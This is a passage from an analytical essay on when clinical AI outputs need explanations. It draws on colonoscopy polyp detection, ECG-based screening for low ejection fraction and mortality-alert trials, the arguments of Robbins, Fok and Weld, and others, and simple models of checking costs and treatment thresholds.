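The software also flags things that are not polyps. *Evaluation efficacy and accuracy of a real-time computer-aided polyp detection system* notes that some studies have reported a high false-positive rate. Endoscopists seem able to dismiss most of these false alarms with a quick look. In the Taiwanese trial, they removed growths with no potential to become cancer at a rate of 4.6% with the software and 4.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hsu and colleagues take this as a sign that endoscopists could tell false alerts from real lesions. The main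 drawback was the extra time, about 50 seconds per patient.

Guideline panels have nevertheless been cautious. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) makes no recommendation for or against the software in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, citing very low certainty about its effect on cancer cases and deaths. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that the medical journal The BMJ worked on the same evidence review but recommended against the software. A co-author of the AGA guideline complained in Patient Care Online (2025) that the software currently finds "easy-to-detect lesions".

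England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has been more willing to let hospitals try it. NICE's *New AI tools could help save lives by spotting warning signs* reports that its committee decided hospitals could use five detection systems while collecting evidence for four years. These panels are mainly uncertain whether finding more small adenomas prevents cancer, and explaining each box would not help settle that.

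NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) is stricter about software that classifies polyps by type, allowing its use only in research. A classification can be harder to check than a box marking a possible polyp. If the software classifies a polyp as harmless and the endoscopist leaves it in place, no pathologist will examine it.

Regular use might also weaken endoscopists' own skills. Hsu and colleagues mention an observational study that raised this concern. In their own trial, the adenoma detection rate without the software was 52.9% in the first half and 53.7% in the second, so there was no sign of decline. But about half of the trial's colonoscopies were done without the software, which kept the endoscopists in practice. Endoscopists who use it for every patient would not get that practice. If their skills declined, they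 would find fewer of the polyps that the software misses and be worse at judging its boxes.

### Robbins on decisions and outputs

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do. He considers Floridi and colleagues' principle of explicability misdirected because it applies to the system that makes the decision. Robbins would demand a reason if his daughter hit her brother, but he would not mind if she suddenly started dancing and could not say why. Needing a reason for the hitting does not mean that children must be able to explain everything they do.

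Robbins would first work out which decisions need reasons, then keep black boxes away from those decisions and allow them elsewhere. For example, if a bank's software wrongly flags a card payment as fraud, the customer can confirm the payment, so the bank does not need to know why the software flagged it.

Robbins's medical example is software that classifies moles. If it labels a mole malignant, doctors do a biopsy. Dermatologists make the same first judgement by eye and struggle to describe what a malignant mole looks like. Nobody requires them to explain their judgement, so Robbins sees no reason to require an explanation from software, especially software that outperforms them. He acknowledges that such software may do worse on dark skin, but treats this as a problem of accuracy, which doctors would need to look for by testing the software on patients with different skin tones.

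Robbins adds that requiring explanations creates a catch-22. An explanation gives a person control over a decision only if she knows which considerations are acceptable. But if she already knows them, she could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

This goes too far, because recognising a bad reason is easier than listing all the good ones. A radiologist could not write a complete set of rules for diagnosing lung cancer, but she would distrust a diagnosis based on an artefact outside the lung.

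In *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), published in the Journal of Human-Technology Relations, Robbins sorts AI outputs by whether they are verifiable, meaning that there is an independent way to establish whether they were correct. Anyone can look at a photograph to see whether it contains a cat, and a biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous. He also counts outputs as verifiable in what he calls game scenarios, where a clear win or loss shows whether a move was good. This works in chess because the moves alone determine the result, which is rarely true outside games.

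Robbins's non-verifiable outputs include "ideals", his term for judgements about what is best or most likely. A company that hires the candidate its software ranked first cannot know whether another applicant would have been better, even if it is pleased with her. Robbins also classes generated text as non-verifiable because its success depends on its purpose, although readers can verify the factual claims in it. A clinical summary consists largely of such claims, so links to the record are useful even though no test could show that the summary as a whole was correct.

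Robbins does not discuss treatment recommendations, but they look like ideals. Even if a patient recovers on the recommended drug, another might have worked better. Risk estimates such as the ward patient's 30% are also hard to verify, because a single outcome cannot confirm a probability.

Robbins thinks explanations of verifiable outputs can have scientific value but have no ethical value. An explanation might show researchers an unexpected feature in cancerous moles and so give them a hypothesis to test, but the doctor treating the patient gets all the control she needs from the biopsy.

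He thinks people have good reason to want an explanation for outputs they cannot verify, but that post hoc methods cannot provide a trustworthy one. He compares the user to someone judging a translation from German without knowing any German. He therefore advises avoiding black boxes wherever interpretability is required, so his defence of unexplained outputs covers only part of what clinical systems produce.

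### Explanations that make checking possible

Robbins treats checking as a substitute for explanation, but Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer.

An explanation can make an AI's answer easier to check, as a maze illustrates. If an AI says only that a route exists from the entrance to the exit, the user must either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much faster than searching for a route. Similarly, a box round a polyp or a link to a source note lets a clinician check the AI's output without repeating the whole search.

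A list of weighted factors rarely lets a clinician check whether an output is right. The ward doctor might learn that the 30% estimate rose because of her patient's oxygen requirement and lactate, but not whether 30% is correct. Fok and Weld describe two ways such explanations can mislead. A user may accept a wrong answer because the reasons given for it are plausible, or she may reject a right answer, or have to work out the problem from the beginning, because the reasons are poor.

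They also argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation reflects what the model computed. If a written rationale cites the note recording a penicillin reaction, a doctor can confirm the reaction whether or not the model used that note. This answers the usual objection to post hoc explanations, but only for explanations that cite evidence outside the model.

The content an explanation needs depends on the question. Fok and Weld imagine a user asking which of three exits is closest to the entrance. They predict that drawing the route to one exit would not help much, because the user would still have to find the routes to the other two. Showing the shortest route to each exit would let her compare them. Similarly, reasons in favour of a recommended drug do not show that it is better than the alternatives, so a doctor would need the evidence for each option.

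To support their thesis, Fok and Weld classified 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation allowed users to verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In the 24 where it did not, people working with the AI outperformed both in three, and in those three, showing only the AI's answer and its confidence had the same effect.

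The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made the classification themselves after the results were known, which could have influenced how they classified borderline cases. Only one comparison, a study of sepsis treatment, involved medicine, and its explanations did not allow verification.

### When a check is worth its cost

Robbins's argument about moles leaves out the cost of a biopsy. Even a quick look takes time that the doctor could spend on something else. A simple rule is that a check is worth making when

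cost of the check < q × d × H

where q is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error if there is one, and H is the harm avoided by finding it. Cost and harm must be in the same units.

Suppose q is 0.05, d is 0.8 and H is 100. The expected benefit of a check is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4, so the check is worth making if its burden, measured in the same units, is less than 4.

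A useful explanation can make a check worthwhile by reducing the effort it takes. Searching a long chart to confirm one sentence in a summary might take an effort of 10, which a link to the right note could reduce to 1. An explanation can also raise d. Suppose a doctor skimming the chart would notice only one error in five. The expected benefit would be 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1, too little to justify a check that takes an effort of 2. If highlighting the relevant passages raised d to 0.8, the benefit would again be 4, enough to justify the same check. An explanation that merely makes a wrong output more convincing would lower d.

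The value of q should be specific to the output in front of the doctor, and the system's overall error rate can be a poor estimate of it. When 1% of patients have the disease, the earlier tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is wrong in 99 of every 108 positive results but only 1 of every 892 negative results. With d and H unchanged, checking is worth up to 73 for a positive result and less than 0.1 for a negative one. Missing a disease may do far more harm than treating a healthy person, but the harm would have to be about 800 times greater to cancel out this difference. This helps to explain why doctors biopsy the moles that software flags and leave most of the others alone.

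The rule also assumes a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose checking leads the doctor to reject 2% of correct outputs, and each rejection causes a harm of 50. This adds an expected harm of 0.95 × 0.02 × 50, or about 1, and reduces the benefit of the check in the first example from 4 to about 3.

### Where checking fails

If the software misses a polyp, no box appears and the endoscopist has nothing to check. An explanation can't help, because there is no alert to explain. She can find the polyp only by inspecting the whole bowel herself, which is the task the software was supposed to help with. As long as she searches as carefully as before, the software can only add to what she finds, but if she relies on the software and searches less carefully, both may miss the same polyp.

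Robbins comes close to this problem in his 2019 paper when he discusses software that, like the Copenhagen system, listens for cardiac arrests in emergency calls. He claims that it cannot cause harm, because any arrest it misses would have gone unrecognised without it. In a footnote, he notes a colleague's concern that operators might start to assume there is no arrest unless the software reports one. They could then miss arrests they would once have recognised, so whether the software is harmless depends on how operators react when it reports no arrest.

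The mole example has the same weakness. If the software labels a melanoma harmless, the patient may go home without a biopsy that could have revealed the error, because nobody had a reason to order one. A clinic could estimate how often this happens by following up patients whose moles the software cleared, though the follow-up might come too late for some of them.

Checking an output is also harder when time or equipment is short. In *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026) discuss clinics in low- and middle-income countries, where doctors see many patients and have little time for each. Reviewing and approving every AI recommendation adds to their workload. Doctors in richer settings who doubt an output can order another test or ask a specialist, but these clinics often have neither option. Susanto and colleagues conclude that explanations are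 critical there.

Explanations are a poor replacement for the missing tests. Susanto and colleagues cite studies of tools that estimate the risk of a blood clot in the lung, in which highlighting a patient's risk factors helped clinicians interpret and trust the output. But the risk factors cannot show whether the patient has a clot. A clinician might notice from them that someone entered the wrong heart rate, which is useful but catches only one kind of error. The accuracy record may not help much either. Susanto and colleagues cite a review of AI evaluations in clinical settings in which every study took place in a high-income country.

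Some clinicians may also check less than others, even when they are able to. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Their software plotted a patient's risk over successive visits, listed the most influential factors and added a written recommendation. Users could open the underlying data and compare it with the prediction.

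The researchers had usable screen recordings of nine senior clinicians and three juniors, defined as having five years' experience or less. The seniors examined points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for the juniors. The seniors also moved more often between a patient's history and current results. They took slightly longer over each case with the software than without it, while the juniors' average time fell from 111 seconds to 75.

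Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight clinicians. With the software, accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among the five seniors and fell from 73% to 60% among the three juniors. Neither change was statistically significant, and with so few clinicians, one or two cases could have produced much of the difference. Cursor movements are also an imperfect measure of checking, since a clinician can study a graph without touching it. The study does not establish that juniors check less, but it gives a reason to investigate whether they do.

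The Taiwanese colonoscopy trial was more encouraging, as less experienced endoscopists appeared to gain the most from the software. This may be because its output is easier to check than a risk estimate. The software marks one spot with a box, and a junior endoscopist has the training to recognise a polyp there. To check a risk estimate, a junior doctor has to search through months of results and already know which ones should change the prediction.

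## Tasks beyond the clinician's own ability

A senior doctor can sometimes check a risk estimate that a junior cannot, but experience makes little difference when no clinician could have reached the software's answer from the same data. Clinicians then cannot check the output by doing the task themselves. Unless they can confirm it another way, they have only the accuracy record to rely on, so the case for requiring an explanation looks strongest here.

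### Three kinds of inability

Clinicians cannot do some tasks because they cannot see the signal. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors read it for abnormal rhythms and signs of a heart attack, but they have had little success using it to judge how strongly the heart pumps. The usual measure of pumping is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how deep learning models can detect a low ejection fraction from ECG patterns that people struggle to notice.

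Other tasks involve more facts than anyone can combine. A doctor can read and understand any entry in a patient's chart, but the neural network that Rajkomar and colleagues built used far more data points for a single patient than anyone could weigh against each other.

A prognosis is difficult for a different reason. The outcome has not happened yet, so no test today could show whether the man will die during his stay. Doctors do make prognoses, and experienced ones may make them well, but both doctors and the software can only estimate a probability.

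One output can involve several of these difficulties. The man's 30% estimate combines more facts than a doctor could and concerns an event that has not happened. Software that predicts death from an ECG relies on a signal doctors cannot see to estimate an outcome nobody can yet know.

Even when a task is beyond the clinician, she may be able to confirm the result. The table gives an example of each combination.

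| | She can confirm the result in time | She cannot confirm the result in time |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician can do the task | Recognising a polyp inside a box drawn by software | Calculating a ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke from a published equation |
| The clinician cannot do the task | Detecting a low ejection fraction from an ECG | Predicting death within 90 days from an ECG |

The ten-year equation is an example from Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), an article based on the views of Stanford medical professor Nigam Shah. The equation multiplies and adds nine main facts, including age, cholesterol and smoking. A doctor can redo the calculation, see that high cholesterol raised the result and prescribe a drug to lower it. Although she cannot confirm the risk itself, she has her own reasons to take it seriously.

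The clinician has no such reasons with either ECG tool. Researchers have tested both kinds in randomised trials without relying on explanations, and a further test can confirm the results of only one of them.

### A finding that a scan can confirm

An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, measures the ejection fraction. A low ejection fraction can be treated and often causes no symptoms at first, but scanning everyone would cost too much. Many patients have an ECG anyway, so software that reads ECGs could help doctors decide whom to scan.

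Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, tested this idea in American primary care. They randomly assigned 120 care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals either to receive the software's results or to work as usual. The trial included 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure who had an ECG as part of routine care. The software analysed the ECGs in both groups and flagged 6% of patients as likely to have a low ejection fraction, defined as 50% or less.

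When the software flagged a patient, the clinician received an email suggesting an echocardiogram. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, a companion study, the accompanying report gave the result, a brief description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions. Clinicians who neither ordered a scan nor gave a reason for declining one got follow-up emails. The report's description of the algorithm was useful background but did not explain why the software had flagged that patient.

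*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial with 13,631 inpatients at a teaching hospital in Taiwan, all under the care of doctors who were not heart specialists. In earlier testing, the software had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 89%. Doctors in the alert group saw an on-screen warning when it flagged one of their patients, as it did for about 9% of those patients.

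| | US, with alerts | US, without | Taiwan, with alerts | Taiwan, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients: new diagnosis of low ejection fraction | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| All patients: had an echocardiogram | 19.2% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 17.3% |
| Flagged patients: new diagnosis | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| Flagged patients: had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% | 42.5% |
| Flagged patients who had a scan: low ejection fraction | about 39% | about 38% | 34% | 20% |

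The American trial counted diagnoses over 90 days and the Taiwanese trial over 30 days. The American percentages in the last row are calculated on the assumption that every diagnosis came from a scan.

In both trials, alerts led to about one extra diagnosis for every 200 to 250 patients. American doctors made the extra diagnoses by scanning more of the flagged patients, and their scans found a low ejection fraction about as often as scans did without alerts. Taiwanese doctors did not scan more flagged patients but seem to have chosen better which ones to scan. This may be because they consulted heart specialists about 29% of flagged patients, compared with 24% without alerts. Tsai and colleagues thought of this comparison only after seeing their data, so they treat it as a hypothesis.

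The Taiwanese result also deserves some caution because the team changed its plan. It had registered a trial of 84,000 patients at several centres that would count only ejection fractions of 35% or less, over 90 days. It instead ran the trial at one centre, with a threshold of 50% and a period of 30 days, and did not update the registration until October 2024, more than a year after the last patients enrolled.

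Ahmed and colleagues pooled these two trials with a third, of 1,195 pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. They found 36% more new diagnoses with the software (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 patients screened. They call the certainty of this evidence high in their text but rate it low in a table, partly because the doctors knew which patients had alerts. The lower rating seems more reliable because the table gives detailed reasons for it.

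A clinician who wants to know whether an alert is right would learn far more from the scan than from an explanation. Most flagged patients who had a scan did not have a low ejection fraction, and doctors could establish this without knowing what the software had found in the ECG. But about half of the flagged patients in the American alert group, and nearly two-thirds of those in the Taiwanese one, had no scan during the trial. Their doctors may have had good reasons, but these patients' alerts were never confirmed or ruled out during the trial.

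Neither trial shows that the extra diagnoses helped patients. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, notes that researchers did not design the trials to test this. In Taiwan, 4.3% of patients in the alert group died within 30 days, about the same as the 4.5% in the other group. Researchers would need longer trials to find out whether earlier diagnosis keeps people alive or out of hospital, and explaining each alert would not help answer that question.

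### A warning that no test can confirm

Many of the same Taiwanese researchers also tested software that uses an ECG to predict death. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 15,965 patients under 39 physicians to care with or without the software's reports and warnings. The software warned the physician when a patient's risk score was higher than 95% of scores in an earlier reference population. About 10% of patients in the emergency department and on the wards exceeded this threshold, because they were sicker than that population.

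Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death in the two groups over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the result only just reached statistical significance. The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). These patients also received more intensive care if their doctors saw the warning.

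Trials of medical AI rarely measure deaths as their primary outcome. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials had done so. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from 2026, found no other randomised trial that reported a reduction in deaths as its primary outcome.

The warning did not identify what was wrong with the patient. In the control group, where doctors saw no warnings, Lin and colleagues found that a high score was associated with death from heart attacks, cancer and sepsis. Across all patients, the score was most closely related to age, heart rate and an early warning score based on vital signs. That pattern gives a doctor some idea of what the software responds to, but it doesn't explain why the software flagged a particular patient.

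The trial may still have worked because the warning prompted doctors to do something they were able to do. In the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023), Lin said that doctors would have given intensive care to obviously ill patients anyway. The patients who benefited most had less obvious signs, and the alert led doctors to re-evaluate them. If so, the doctor could not confirm the risk of death, but she could examine the patient again, perhaps find an infection or a failing heart, and treat what she had found herself.

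This is Lin's interpretation, and the published paper says that researchers have yet to work out exactly how the alerts reduced deaths. Death rates from heart disease among high-risk patients also differed by a surprisingly large amount, at 0.2% in the alert group and 2.4% in the control group. With roughly 800 such patients in each group, that is about 2 deaths compared with 19, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The trial took place at two hospitals, and many of the researchers could profit from the software's use outside Taiwan's military hospitals, so an independent trial elsewhere would be valuable.

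More recent studies have mostly added evidence about accuracy. *Prognostic Significance of AI-Enhanced ECG for Emergency Department Patients* examined 11,508 past visits in which patients had two ECGs before going home. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.79 using the first ECG and 0.83 using the second. Tsaban, Harari and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Serial Electrocardiograms for Prediction of All-Cause Mortality*, used past records of adults over 50 to develop a model that predicts death within a year. Because both studies used existing records, they cannot show whether patients do better when doctors see the predictions.

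### Can a clinician judge the explanation?

A doctor who receives a warning from AI software may examine her patient again and find nothing new. She must then decide whether to move him to intensive care based on the warning alone. She is responsible for this decision but has no grounds of her own for it. Accepting the warning means deferring to software she does not understand, and she cannot say what is wrong with the warning if she rejects it.

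Blackman and Veerapen quote several authors who consider this unacceptable. One asks how anyone can hold clinicians responsible while denying them "the epistemic means to live up to this responsibility". Another rejects London's comparison with lithium because a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about her patient led her to choose it, even though she does not know how the drug works. If a black box recommends a treatment, she does not know which facts about her patient led to the recommendation.

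Blackman and Veerapen's reply about treatment recommendations also applies to predictions. An explanation can improve a clinician's decision only if she can assess it. If she has no other information on which to base the decision, she cannot assess the explanation and must rely on the evidence that the system works, as she would with a black box.

They add that doctors already manage without full explanations. They cite one estimate that as many as two in three patients have some symptom for which doctors give them no biological cause. Doctors also diagnose some conditions by exclusion, ruling out every other likely cause. This comparison supports their argument less than it seems to. Even if she doesn't know what causes the illness, a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can explain her diagnosis by listing the conditions she considered and the tests that ruled them out.

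The main weakness in their reply is that a clinician who cannot do a task may still know a lot that is relevant to it. How much she knows depends on why she cannot do it.

The case against requiring explanations is strongest when the AI uses a signal that clinicians cannot read themselves. For example, a heat map might highlight the end of each heartbeat on an ECG as the reason the AI suspects a low ejection fraction. Even a cardiologist could not say whether the highlighted shape was a good reason, because cardiologists do not know how to read ejection fraction from an ECG. The heat map might reveal a gross error, such as a loose electrode that distorted part of the trace. Otherwise it would give the clinician little to judge, and an echocardiogram would be much more informative.

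Some authors go further and compare such software to an MRI scanner, which most doctors use but cannot explain. Blackman and Veerapen reject this comparison because the radiologists who interpret the images do understand the physics. The distinction is fair, but it raises a problem for their own position. If it matters that somebody understands how an MRI image arises, then the fact that nobody can say what the ECG software responds to should count against that software.

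Their reply is much weaker when the difficulty is the number of facts. The ward doctor cannot calculate a risk from thousands of entries, but she can recognise a wrong entry. A list of factors might show that an oxygen saturation of 62% added 12 points to the man's risk. She remembers that the sensor had slipped off his finger, and a new reading gives 95%. She then knows that the 30% estimate depended partly on an error, and she can ask for a new one using the correct reading.

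The list helps her catch an error only if it reflects what the model actually used and includes the factor that contains the error. A simple program that flags implausible readings might have caught the same mistake. Even a list with no errors would not show that 30% is the right figure. In this kind of task, an explanation can more easily give her a good reason to doubt an output than to accept it.

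A clinician may also recognise a faulty inference from correct data. Blackman and Veerapen quote a well-known example in which pneumonia patients with asthma did well because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care, and a model appeared to show that asthma protected people from severe pneumonia. If 5% of these patients die with that care and 20% would die without it, a model trained on hospital records will put their risk at 5%. That is a good forecast for patients who will receive intensive care, but using it to decide who needs that care could be disastrous. A test on past patients would not reveal the problem, because they had received the care too. A clinician who saw that the model had lowered its estimate of her patient's risk because of asthma would have good reason to object, even though she could not have calculated the risk herself.

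London answers that the model did what its data allowed. It estimated the risk of death under standard practice, which includes intensive care for people with asthma. Given full information about treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without that care. Adding this information is a sensible remedy and does not require an explanation for every patient. But somebody first has to notice that the treatment data are missing, and one way to notice is to see asthma listed as a protective factor.

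An explanation of a prognosis cannot reveal whether the predicted event will happen, but it can show the clinician whether the prediction assumes a treatment her patient will not get or leaves out something important she knows about him. If she knows he has refused a ventilator, for example, a prediction based on patients who accepted one may be too optimistic. Blackman and Veerapen are therefore right only about explanations that contain nothing the clinician can assess. Such explanations are probably common for ECGs and much less common for predictions based on a patient's chart.

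### Visits by a priest

A clinician can also draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation she fully understands. Stanford HAI describes a model for predicting deaths in hospital in which two of the strongest signs were a visit by a priest and the transfer of consent to the patient's next of kin. Both tend to happen because people already expect the patient to die, and neither causes the death.

Shah worries that clinicians who saw these factors would needlessly distrust an accurate model. He argues that when a patient is likely to die within 24 hours, it is usually too late for treatment, and the important thing is to call the family. For that purpose, the doctor needs to know only that the model was right nine of the last ten times it made such a prediction.

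It would be a mistake to reject a prediction just because it relies on something that does not cause death, such as a priest's visit. But a doctor who knows that the model relied on the visit can see that the prediction may add nothing to what the staff know, because if a priest has come, somebody has probably called the family already. If she became more certain that the patient was dying because the model agreed with her, she would be counting the same evidence twice.

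The explanation matters even more if the hospital wants to use the model for another purpose, such as choosing patients for early intensive care. A prediction that depends on a priest's visit would usually come too late, so the model would miss the patients whom doctors could still save. Its AUROC might be just as high, because it would still rank dying patients above the rest, but a list of the factors it used would reveal the problem immediately.

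The explanation can therefore help or mislead, depending on how the clinician interprets it. She may reject a correct prediction if she reads the explanation as a list of causes, but she may avoid giving the prediction too much weight if she asks whether the explanation contains anything she did not already know.

### Can an outcome trial replace an explanation?

Shah thinks that "judicious testing should be enough" to justify using a model. He compares the model to a weather forecast, which people use without caring how meteorologists produced it, as long as it is correct. An outcome trial justifies using a model more strongly than accuracy alone, because it measures what happens to patients when clinicians see the output. The result includes the benefit of correct warnings, the harm from false ones and the effect of any warnings that doctors ignore.

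The trial by Lin and colleagues can therefore replace an explanation for the use it tested. A doctor at one of those hospitals who receives a warning has good reason to examine the patient again, because patients whose doctors received such warnings died less often. She does not know whether this particular warning is correct, but she accepts similar uncertainty when she prescribes a drug that worked in a trial, since it may not help her patient.

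The trial would not justify using the same score for a different decision. Doctors in the trial used a high score as a reason to pay more attention to a patient. A false warning might have taken some of their time or led to unnecessary intensive care. If a hospital instead used a low score as a reason to send patients home, the serious errors would be low scores for patients who were not safe to leave, and the trial did not test what would happen to those patients.

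Using a high score as a reason to stop treatment would be worse still. Lin and colleagues found that fewer high-risk patients died when their doctors received warnings, which suggests that some of the predicted deaths were avoidable. A doctor who took the same warning to mean that treatment was futile would be concluding almost the opposite of what the evidence supports. Before stopping treatment, she would need to know whether the score reflected advanced cancer or a treatable infection. She can't learn that from the trial, but she might from a good explanation, or she could find out by examining the patient.

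A doctor who doubts an ECG tool's warning of low ejection fraction can check it with a scan, so she does not need an outcome trial to find out whether it is right. A hospital deciding whether to screen thousands of patients with the tool still needs a trial, because a correct diagnosis may not improve anyone's health. No scan can check the other ECG tool's warning of death, so a trial is the main reason for a doctor to respond to it. Treatment recommendations are harder to support with a trial, because a benefit on average may not show that the recommended option suits one patient's priorities.

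A hospital also can't be sure that the result of an outcome trial will hold there. Nobody knows exactly how the warnings reduced deaths, so it is hard to predict where else they would reduce them. If the benefit came from moving patients to intensive care, a hospital with no free beds might see little of it. If it came from a second examination, a hospital with too few doctors might also see little. A study of what doctors did after each warning would help to settle this, and would probably be more useful to the hospital than an explanation of each ECG.

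The trial compared warnings with no warnings, so it does not show whether adding explanations would have saved more lives or fewer. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors to receive no warning, a warning alone or a warning with an explanation. Explanations might help doctors find the underlying illness sooner, but they might also lead doctors to dismiss correct warnings because the reasons looked odd, as Shah fears would happen with the priest.

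## Uncertain outputs and disagreement with the clinician

Even when a system is accurate on average, a doctor may hesitate over one of its outputs because the estimate is uncertain or she disagrees with it. An explanation can help in some of these cases, but in others a good measure of the uncertainty or a calculation from the accuracy record is more informative.

### Chance and ignorance

Part of the uncertainty in the ward patient's 30% risk of death comes from chance in the course of his illness. Out of ten patients with the same findings, three might die and seven survive, with nothing in their charts to show who would die. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Data from more past cases would not remove it, but a new kind of measurement, such as a better blood test, might help predict which patients would die.

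The rest, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, comes from the limits of the model's data on patients like him. Suppose the 30% reflected 3,000 deaths among 10,000 similar patients. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of risks compatible with the data, would run from 29% to 31%. If it reflected three deaths among ten patients, the interval would run from about 11% to 60%. The doctor's screen could show 30% in both cases.

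A neural network does not count similar patients in this way, so developers have to estimate its ignorance indirectly. One method is to train several versions of the model on different samples of the data and compare their outputs for the same patient. Five versions might give one patient risks of 28%, 29%, 30%, 31% and 32%, and another patient 5%, 10%, 30%, 45% and 60%. Both sets average 30%. For an outcome that either happens or does not, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

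p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the risk predicted by version i and p̄ is the average across versions. The first term on the right measures chance and the second measures disagreement between versions. The total is 0.21 for both patients, but disagreement makes up 0.0002 of it for the first patient and 0.043, about a fifth, for the second.

This method misses errors that all the versions share. If the training data included hardly any dialysis patients, all five versions might give the same wrong figure. An explanation could help a doctor notice this. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, and a high level often signals sudden kidney damage, but dialysis patients have high levels all the time. A doctor who saw that creatinine had raised her dialysis patient's estimated risk would have a reason to doubt the estimate. However, no explanation could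 help her predict which of ten truly similar patients will die.

### Problems that nobody has fully specified

A system can also give a precise answer to the wrong question. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that the need for explanations comes from incompleteness in how a problem is formulated, which it distinguishes from uncertainty. Engineers can measure the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, whereas incompleteness produces an unmeasured bias.

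Their medical example is a system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will keep to their treatment. Suppose one drug lowers cholesterol by 50% in people who take it, but only 40% of patients keep taking it. A milder drug lowers cholesterol by 35%, and 80% of patients keep taking it. The average reduction across all patients is 20% with the first drug and 28% with the second. Software that considered only the effect in people who take the drug would recommend the first with high confidence. That confidence would be justified for patients who keep taking the drug, but the doctor needs to know which drug works better when some patients will stop.

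If an explanation showed that the recommendation depended only on the expected fall in cholesterol, the doctor could see what was missing. But she could learn the same thing from a general description of the software's goal, which she would need to read only once. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that explanations are only one way to expose such gaps.

They see no need for explanations when a wrong result has no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use. Their examples are sorting mail by postal code and avoiding aircraft collisions. The second exemption is close to Holm's Validation View, but it also requires that people understand the problem. Detecting a low ejection fraction from an ECG arguably qualifies, because the question is narrow and a scan can answer it. Recommending a treatment usually does not, because a good choice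 also depends on side effects, cost and what the patient wants.

### The treatment threshold

Uncertainty matters to a doctor only if resolving it could change what she does. Suppose software estimates the probability p that a patient has a bacterial infection, and she must decide whether to give antibiotics. Let B be the benefit of treating an infected patient and C the harm of treating an uninfected one. Treatment does more good than harm on average when

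p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

If C is 1 and B is 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. The threshold varies between patients. For someone who has reacted badly to antibiotics before, C might be 3, which would raise the threshold to 25%.

With a treatment threshold of 10%, a clinician should treat if the estimate is 60% with a range of 40% to 80%. Every value in the range favours treatment, so an explanation that moved the estimate within it would not change her decision. If the estimate is 12% with a range of 5% to 25%, treatment is still slightly better on average, with a net benefit of 0.12 × 9 − 0.88 × 1 = 0.2, but the range includes probabilities at which she should not treat.

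More information can help in the second case. Suppose the range reflects two kinds of patient that the software cannot distinguish: 65% have a 5% probability of infection and 35% have a 25% probability, which gives the average of 12%. If the doctor knew which kind her patient was, she would treat only the second kind, for whom the net benefit is 1.5. The average benefit would rise from 0.2 to 0.35 × 1.5, or about 0.53. If the probabilities were instead 40% and 80%, she would treat both kinds, so telling them apart would not change her decision.

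Suppose an explanation shows that the software raised its estimate from 6% to 12% because of a fast heart rate, and the doctor knows that the patient has just used an inhaler that speeds up the heart. She then has reason to put the probability below 10% and hold off. A quick blood test might be more informative, so the explanation is most useful when no test would give a result in time.

### Stated confidence, answer sets and abstention

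Developers can report how uncertain an output is without explaining the output, most simply by stating a probability for each answer. These probabilities are reliable only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time.

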